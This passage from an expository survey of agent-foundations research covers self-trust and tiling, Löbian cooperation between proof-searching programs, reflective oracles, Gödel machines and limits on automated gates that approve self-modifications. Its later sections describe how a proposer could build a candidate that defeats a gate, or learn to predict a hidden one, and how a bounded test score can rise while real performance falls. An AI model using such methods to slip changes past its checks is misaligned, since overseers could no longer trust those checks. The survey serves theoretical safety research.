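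Their last theorem has the agent reason about how it will decide. It needs five assumptions.

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* A self-modifying act is worth as much as an act that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
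- *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the best combination of a present act and a later response. The agent expects at least as much utility from "whichever later response belongs to the best combination" as from that response when it is named.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0.

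Suppose a self-modifying act would force a later response r. Fine-grained fairness implies that this act is worth no more than some ordinary act now followed by r, and so no more than the best combination of an ordinary act and a later response. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent can expect at least this much from an ordinary act now, if its later response is whichever one belongs to the best combination. Action coordination implies that this response will also look best on its own, and knowledge of the decision procedure implies that the agent already expects to choose it. Some ordinary act is therefore at least as good as the modification.

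Vingean reflection requires that the agent not need to know which response it will choose, and this agent meets that requirement. But its trust in its later choice depends mostly on faith in joint argmax. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement. Suppose the agent has calculated that response A is worth 10 and response B is worth 4, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will pick B when it calculates later. It then expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from its later choice, and would give up as much as 0.6 to lock in A now. Faith in joint argmax rules out the very doubt that might lead a bounded agent to rewrite itself.

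The same doubt protects the agent from procrastination. An agent that fully trusts its later choices assigns a value of 1 both to pressing the button now and to waiting. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so it doesn't break this tie. An agent that sees even a small chance of its successors failing has a reason to press the button now.

### Trust in logical inductors

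An agent can doubt its later calculations only if its credences do not assume logical omniscience. A logical inductor comes to trust its later credences, but this does not settle whether it will trust its later acts. In 2018, Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about trust in later acts.

His agent uses an inductor's expectations to choose between two acts each day. Its utility is a known, computable function of the whole infinite series of acts, and acts far in the future affect it only slightly. The agent considers letting another efficient program choose for the next k days, where k is fixed. Under the theorem, the agent's expected gain from doing so, measured relative to what is still at stake, eventually falls to zero or below.

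The theorem assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "the act I will choose" as from the specific act that looks best to it. This must hold even if another program chose several of the agent's recent acts. An environment with two possible acts can violate the assumption by predicting which one the agent will choose and rewarding only the other. The agent then expects zero utility from "the act I will choose", but may expect 1/2 from each act when it considers them by name.

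The theorem also leaves out most of what makes trust difficult:

- The agent compares itself only with programs whose choices it can calculate in advance, so the result does not meet the Vingean requirement. It does not cover a program that consults the inductor's own later prices.
- Utility depends only on the acts themselves, so nothing in the environment can react to a prediction of them. In Newcomb's problem the agent learns to take both boxes.
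- The traders need a record of all past acts. If the agent forgets what it did, its later judgement may rest on less information than it has now.
- The number of days k cannot grow over time. Trust over a longer period requires the prices to have learned more relations, and new ones may appear faster than the inductor learns them.

The last problem is like that of a swimmer who is confident that anyone who kept swimming would reach an island, but stays ashore because she fears she would give up on the way.

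Demski and colleagues want a theorem showing that a UDT agent that uses an inductor learns from its calculations unless it has a good reason not to. Such an agent has poor initial credences, so it should not ignore everything it has calculated since. They draw an analogy to a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some test tosses, which stand in for calculations. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after those same test tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay 10 for the chance of 100 only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over all the test tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

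UDT also needs a list of possible observations. For an inductor, each observation would have to be a complete list of its prices, but a sentence stating all these prices is too long for the inductor to have priced yet. Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign credences to such sentences that makes each day's change in prices an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would allow a tiling theorem. These conditions include that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values, and that confidence in a general statement carry over to its instances.

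### An attempt to remove omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later note, tries to prove such a theorem. It first observes that if faith in joint argmax is wrong by at most ε, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε, because no other step of the proof increases the error. It then applies the boundedly rational agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to a repeated decision and argues that the average error tends to zero.

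The argument is incomplete. Its main theorem assumes the coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help, without showing that any inductor satisfies them. It also assumes that the response with the highest true value is not a self-modification. This second assumption is almost the conclusion of the original theorem, so the note mainly adds that the agent's estimates will come to reflect it.

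Another version drops this assumption but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. According to the note itself, this does not help with a decision that the agent faces only once. It is also unsuitable if one of the combinations is fatal. The agent also learns the values of whole combinations, which leaves unanswered the original question of whether to trust a separate later choice.

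Both versions still cover only self-modifications that change a single response, and they guarantee only a long-run average. The agent may still prefer to modify itself on infinitely many occasions, as long as these become rare enough or the preference becomes weak enough. If a modification is irreversible, one such occasion is enough for the agent to lose its original design.

### Does the obstacle matter to agents that do not act on proofs?

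Critics argue that the Löbian obstacle comes from an unrealistic design. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, and few practical systems would wait for a proof before every act. Demski himself has lost interest in the logical approach, because he expects probabilistic theorems to be strong enough and thinks it is better to establish safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof for each act. Other critics note that engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no program can do this in every case. They have asked for a concrete example of a useful rewrite that the obstacle would block.

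Some critics also deny that trust requires a proof of soundness. People act on mathematics without proving their axioms sound, so an agent could be built to act on whatever T proves. This works for an assistant that only reports proofs. But an agent built this way in effect uses a stronger system, T plus the assumption that T is sound. A successor built the same way uses that stronger system too, and the agent cannot prove it sound. The agent can approve only successors that are not built this way, so each successor must still use a weaker system than its predecessor.

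Fallenstein and Soares defend formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though they agree it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving agents to use it when the agents need very high confidence in a successor. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If an agent rewrites itself a billion times, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake each time, it has about a 37% chance of making none. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems attach proofs to their modifications, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting.

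Such proofs run into the obstacle only when the successor's good behaviour depends on the truth of proofs it has yet to find, because the agent must then assume that everything the successor will prove is true. An agent can prove without this assumption that a new program never writes outside its own memory. A designer can also keep part of the agent fixed, such as its learning procedure, and let only the rest improve. Demski worries that a learning procedure we do not understand may produce components that try to improve themselves anyway.

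Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from having high confidence in its successors, as critics point out. But the procrastination paradox can arise even when an agent does not rely on proofs, and the strongest theorem for UDT 1.0 still assumes that the agent already rates its unknown later choices as highly as the best ones it can name. An agent that tests its successors instead of proving things about them must still decide whether to trust them in situations it has not tested.

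## Can bounded agents predict one another?

An agent that approves a successor has to predict a program that will run later, but when two agents meet, each may have to predict a program that is trying to predict it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would choose the same side as the second, and the second would choose the opposite side from the first. No pair of choices can both match and differ, so at least one player must fail to predict the other.

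If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. As Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a device that solved the halting problem would not help, because it could predict ordinary programs but not programs that use the same device.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs can sometimes predict each other by proving facts about each other's code instead of running it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both defect.

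In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

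FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, however the opponent's code is written. Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other forever, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and at first none of them reached the right answer by a valid argument.

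According to *Math for AI safety*, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Each FairBot's search then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Both therefore cooperate, so φ is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning from the programs' code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both searches succeed and each player gets 2 instead of 1. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, Löb's theorem led an agent to take the smaller note.

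If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. (If the opponent halts and defects, PA only needs to be consistent, because PA can prove that the opponent defects.) Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who replaced one of them with a program that defects against FairBot would get 1 instead of 2.

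FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Critch argues that no program can gain by switching from mutual cooperation to defection. This is a reply to the objection that FairBot is still making a mistake if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can then affect the other, so it seems that either program could gain by printing "defect" instead. However, the objection depends on changing one program's output while keeping fixed a proof about that output.

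### When proofs may have at most k symbols

Against a program that always defects, FairBot searches forever for a proof that its opponent cooperates and never gives an answer. Critch therefore defines FairBotₖ, which checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is very small, FairBotₖ defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof of that fact, though short, is longer than k symbols.

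Löb's theorem does not apply directly to FairBotₖ, because the proofs get longer at each step of the derivation. Critch worked out how much longer they get. His system writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations, so a proof need not repeat a long formula. Three costs matter:

- Joining a proof of φ → χ with a symbols to a proof of φ with b symbols gives a proof of χ with a + b symbols plus a constant.
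- Applying a general theorem to one particular number k gives a proof whose length grows only with log k.
- If φ has a proof of k symbols, the system can prove that fact in E(k) symbols, where the function E depends on how efficiently the system can describe and check its own proofs.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that E(c × log k) grows more slowly than k for every constant c. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For example, let p(k) be "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the first condition holds.

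The threshold exists because the proof of cooperation must fit within k symbols. Most of that proof is the same for every k, and only the part that mentions k grows, roughly with log k. If the fixed part had a million symbols, a limit of half a million would be too small, so both programs would find no proof and defect. A limit of two million would leave plenty of room, since writing that number takes only 21 binary digits. The derivation also refers to shorter proofs, and k must be large enough for these to fit too.

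The two programs can have different limits on proof length and different code, even in different programming languages. Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and if it adds to its limit an allowance that increases with the length of its opponent's code. He proves that any two fair agents cooperate once both limits are large enough, provided that the allowance grows fast enough.

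### A concrete proof system

Critch left the proof system partly unspecified and thought it reasonable to expect E(k) to grow in proportion to k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these expectations with proofs about a particular system, S. S is PA with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

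For S, they prove that E(k) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is much weaker than a linear one, but it is enough for the bounded Löb theorem because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is at most some power of log k. Any polynomial in log k is eventually smaller than k, though k may have to be very large. If E(x) were exactly x¹⁶ and the argument applied it to a proof of only log₂ k symbols, the result, (log₂ k)¹⁶, would be sure to be less than k only for k above about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³².

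The bounded version of FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solve it for S, with the same limit k for both programs, by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof.

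1. The axioms of S treat the two symbols alike, so the exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length.
2. The exchange also turns each program into the other. It therefore turns "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot".
3. DupocBot searches for a proof of the first statement and CupodBot for a proof of the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
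4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had a proof that it cooperates. S is sound, so this is impossible.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, and with Critch's payoffs DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. CupodBot also does poorly against itself, because two CupodBots both defect when k is large enough. The proof is the same as the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, with the symbols for cooperation and defection exchanged.

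Another program, DIMCID, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that for large enough k it defects against every opponent. If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" follows because the premise is false, so DIMCID finds a proof of that statement and defects. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. DIMCID has acted on a spurious counterfactual, much like the agent that takes the 5.

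### A match that nobody can settle

FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting against them. PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues also studied, defects against these programs. It cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

The second requirement is hard to meet when the opponent is a FairBot, because PrudentBot must prove that the FairBot's proof search will fail. That search would succeed if PA were inconsistent, so PrudentBot must first establish that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The original PrudentBot therefore checks the second requirement in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

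A bounded PrudentBot needs to rule out only short contradictions, but its proof must fit within its own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that if two PrudentBots with limit k cooperate, then S can prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about k symbols. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist, and Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound doesn't settle the question. For large k, two PrudentBots either both cooperate or both defect, depending on whether such proofs exist.

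Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, most of which Anthropic's Claude models wrote. Because Lean checks each theorem, readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to check ten definitions, such as that of proof length, to confirm that the theorems mean what the paper says they mean. An earlier Lean library covered agents with unlimited proof searches, but Duclaux and colleagues know of none before theirs that covered limited searches.

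### How large must k be?

The bounded Löb theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value, and neither does the Lean version. *Math for AI safety* lists the open problem of how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how large a search to allow. A smaller first step would be to write a bounded proof search in a weak system, run it on two particular agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

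Even a modest threshold could be too high in practice if the agents try every possible proof, because a limit of 1,000 symbols allows more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what their programs do because running the searches was impractical. A real agent would need to find the right proof quickly or act on a credence that its opponent will cooperate, such as a logical inductor's price.

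### Simulating the opponent most of the time

Two programs can also simulate each other, provided that each has some chance of acting without a simulation. For example, a program might cooperate immediately with a probability of 1%, and otherwise run its opponent's code to see how the opponent would play against it and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

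This method avoids Löb's theorem, the choice of axioms and the unknown threshold for k, but it gives up FairBot's complete protection against exploitation. A program that always defects gets 3 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.02, while the simulating program averages 0.99. The defector would get 2 by cooperating, so it still has no reason to defect. The simulating program must also wait for its opponent's code to finish, whereas a proof can be much shorter than the run it describes. *Math for AI safety* credits Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with working out which equilibria such programs can reach, and reports that supporters consider simulation more robust than Löb's theorem.

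### Seeing only part of the code

FairBot needs its opponent's exact code, which real agents often cannot see, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player chooses, the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Cooperation is possible only if switching to defection changes what the opponent sees.

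They also ran experiments with eight programs, each of which cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was of a suitable kind. When the programs required 80% confidence, full cooperation was an equilibrium if what they saw removed 48% of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but not if it removed 47%. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation. These figures assume that the short consistency proofs do not exist. If they do, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

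### Reflective oracles

Matching pennies has no stable pair of choices for deterministic players, so neither proof nor simulation can give them one. Game theory usually has each player choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. But it treats players as special objects that can randomise and are separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues instead treat each player as an ordinary program in the other's environment, and explain where the randomness comes from.

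Their programs can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

The oracle can avoid contradiction because it may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong, because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with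 probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

An agent can use this oracle to choose the better of two acts without simulating anyone. Suppose the acts have expected utilities u₁ and u₀, both between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when the first act is better. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, and takes the first act if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. The machine's description can include other agents that choose in the same way.

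In matching pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, heads is worth q and tails 1 − q, so the formula gives q. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − p and tails p, so the formula gives 1 − p.

1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes to the first player, so p would be 1. The second player's number would then be 0, so q would be 0, which contradicts the assumption.
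2. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0. The second player's number would be 1, so q would be 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So q is exactly 1/2. The second player therefore sometimes gets each answer, which the oracle permits only if 1 − p is also exactly 1/2.

Both players choose heads half the time, which is the standard game-theoretic solution, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents defect, because each evaluates its own action while holding the other's fixed. FairBots do better because each bases its action on a proof about the other's action.

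### What reflective oracles cost

The agent has to give up determinism. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a deterministic best policy always exists, but a program with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute one. When two actions are equally good, the agent cannot reliably detect the tie, and its choice depends on the oracle's random answer.

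The oracle also cannot be computable. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. A machine could then use the program to find the oracle's answer about that machine and do the opposite. Because the machine tosses no coins, the oracle's answer about it would have to be a definite yes or no. An error of less than 1/3 is small enough to tell the two apart, so the oracle would always be wrong about the machine.

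A program can still approach a reflective oracle in the limit. Leike and colleagues' method keeps a table of approximate answers to the first k questions and checks that they are consistent with what the machines do in their first k steps. It then extends the table to k + 1 questions, revising earlier answers if no extension works. As with coherent credences, the answers eventually settle, but the program cannot determine when this has happened. But Fallenstein and colleagues show that if a group of programs asks only a fixed, finite set of questions and makes a limited number of calls to the oracle, suitable answers can be found by solving an ordinary finite game.

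### Learning who the other players are

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn about one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players will come close to a Nash equilibrium if they know the game, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always choose the best act given those beliefs, and give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The last condition is hard to meet, because a player's best strategy may be more complicated than any the others have considered.

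Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is always another strategy of this kind, so the condition holds. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. The set of all strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle contains the best responses, as well as every ordinary computable strategy.

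These agents can still fail if they do not know what game they are playing. In Leike and colleagues' example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always chooses heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But each player began with a strong belief that any change would bring zero reward forever, so neither deviates. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this come close to an equilibrium in any computable game, even one they do not know at the start.

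Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend reflective oracles to more than two actions. They prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to an equilibrium, a result the 2016 paper stated without a full proof. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, but they must share the same oracle. The paper also applies the oracles to an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

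An equilibrium can be a bad outcome for the players. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether two agents that use Thompson sampling end up cooperating depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

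## Can a system verify that a change to itself is an improvement?

A program that considers rewriting itself has to predict whether the new version would do better than the old one across all the situations it would later face. Trusting the new version's reasoning is only part of the problem, since a change may also affect memory, speed or tools. The program can look for a proof that the change is an improvement, or try the change out and measure the results.

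### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial code consists of a proof searcher and a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The utility function also accounts for the computing resources the program uses, including those used to search for proofs.

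The proof searcher tries pairs of rewrites and proofs until it proves a target theorem, which states roughly that making the rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 110, but another hour of searching would lead to one that raises it to 130, even after subtracting any utility lost by waiting. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, because continuing to search has higher expected utility. A machine with sound axioms cannot prove the theorem, so it does not make that rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

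Schmidhuber also acknowledges that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one from its axioms. For some contrived environments and utility functions, it can never prove a target theorem at all. A machine with limited resources also misses improvements whose proofs it cannot find in time. Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry us, because humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But engineers adopt software changes every day because they did well in tests, usually without a proof.

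### Programs that must not overrate themselves

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl uses proofs to decide which programs may control it. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with perfect planning. AIXItl considers programs up to a certain length and allows each a fixed number of steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward from following its policy. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the program never overestimates this reward. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate.

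Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXItl may admit no programs. The result depends on the universal machine, the interpreter that runs the programs.

1. Let q be a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, q never halts, but PA cannot prove this.
2. Modify an ordinary universal machine so that at decision k it first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, the machine outputs a promised value of 2, whichever program it is running. Otherwise it runs the program as usual.
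3. No policy is worth more than 1, and PA can prove this. PA therefore proves that if q ever halts, every program overrates itself.
4. If PA proved that some program never overrates itself, it would also prove that q never halts, which a consistent PA cannot do.

No program passes, however high the limits on program length, running time and proof length. Yet the modified machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. PA can prove that the two machines agree on any particular decision, but it cannot prove that they agree on all decisions.

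Nobody would choose this interpreter by accident, and it would not stop AIXItl from working with ZFC, which proves PA consistent. But the same construction works against ZFC if it uses a program that searches for contradictions in ZFC. Leike concludes that the choice of formal system gives AIXItl one more way to fail, and that simpler approximations to AIXI avoid this problem.

### A candidate that does the opposite

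Proofs are only one way to decide on a change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study every possible automatic gate, by which they mean a program that receives the current agent p and a candidate q and either accepts or rejects q. In practice a gate might be a set of tests, a reward model or an automated reviewer. An ideal gate would meet three requirements:

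- It always halts with an answer.
- It is sound, so it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement.
- It is complete, so it never rejects a candidate that is one.

No gate meets all three, even for a very simple score. Let a program score 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and score 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now build a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the gate's answer calls for. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. (A program can refer to its own code in this way by Kleene's recursion theorem, the counterpart for programs of the diagonal lemma.)

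The gate always halts, so it must make one of two mistakes. If it accepts q, it has accepted a program that scores 0 and is no better than p. If it rejects q, it has rejected a program that scores 1.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program can score higher than another. It is close to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, that no program can decide a property of what programs compute unless every program has the property or none does. For a fixed program p, "scores higher than p" is a property of what programs compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. But their proof also produces a specific candidate that defeats a given gate, and they use the same construction for tasks that Rice's theorem does not cover.

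A gate that rejects every change is sound, and one that accepts every change is complete. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, provided its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every pair (p, q) for which a given formal system proves that q is better. No program can list every pair for which this is true, because p may score 0 by running forever, and a complete list of such programs would solve the halting problem. If the proofs missed only finitely many pairs, we could add those to the first program and it would list every true pair, which is impossible.

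### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that no program can always find an improvement among a generator's proposals when there is one, even if it is given the generator's code and does not have to judge every candidate. For any program that attempts this search, they construct a generator that first proposes a candidate q and then proposes p again forever. The candidate q outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q is no better than p. If the search returns anything else, or reports that there is no improvement, it has missed q, the only improvement.

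A gate that tosses coins does no better. Suppose its answer for every pair is wrong with probability at most 1/3, and it always halts, however the coins land. For each pair it can use only a limited number of tosses, so an ordinary program can go through every sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. If the program accepted whenever this probability was at least 1/2, it would be a gate that is always right, which is impossible.

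A designer could also hide the gate's code, so that whoever proposes changes cannot write the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees which changes the gate accepts can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that must halt, so they do not settle whether a person would judge well.

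### What time limits restore

The ideal gate becomes possible if we lower the standard it has to meet. Moser and colleagues give each candidate T steps and count only successes within that limit. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one, so the gate can run every candidate. With a limit of a million steps and 100 proposals, running the current agent and all the candidates takes at most 101 million steps, plus the time to generate the proposals. The gate never returns a candidate whose bounded score is no higher than the current agent's, and if any of the 100 has a higher bounded score, it finds one.

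The contrary candidate q no longer causes a contradiction. To compute the gate's answer, q has to run the gate, which itself runs candidates for up to T steps each. So q runs out of time and gets a bounded score of 0, and by that score the gate correctly rejects it. But if q is left to run, it eventually computes the rejection and outputs 1, so by the original standard the gate has still missed an improvement.

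A designer can choose larger limits for harder cases, as long as a program can calculate them in advance. But the guarantee always applies to the bounded score, and repeated updates can move this score and the true score in opposite directions.

### A rising score and a worsening agent

Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose there are six tasks and a time limit of one minute. The first agent solves all six but takes more than a minute on each. Each update lets the agent solve one more task within the limit but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly.

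| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measures the bounded score without error accepts all three updates, and the agent then solves half as many tasks as before. No program in the series is self-referential or deceptive. The gate cannot detect the losses because slow and wrong answers both score 0.

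Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. If the slow answers take two minutes, a three-minute test gives p₀ a score of 6 and p₃ a score of 3, which exposes the decline. But the construction works for any fixed limit, so a three-minute test would miss the same losses in an agent whose slow answers took four minutes. It is an open question how fast the scores can drift apart when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

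In this model, the true score is never lower than the bounded score, because every answer that passes the test in time is correct. Real tests often accept wrong answers too, and the true score can then be lower than the bounded score.

### Replacing proof with tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's goal but dropped the proofs. They argue that nobody can prove in practice that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. Their system instead improves a coding agent by trial and error. It leaves the underlying language model unchanged and edits the code around it, such as the agent's tools and workflow.

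1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

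After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace a piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Another had it make several attempts and choose the best.

The gains carried over to other tasks and to a newer language model, so they did not come only from fitting the tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the initial agent, although it had never trained on them. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent.

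The archive also shows a drawback of requiring every change to be an improvement. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that rejected every change that lowered the score would have ended that line. A Gödel machine could accept such a change only if it first proved that the change would lead to better results later.

### What later systems select for

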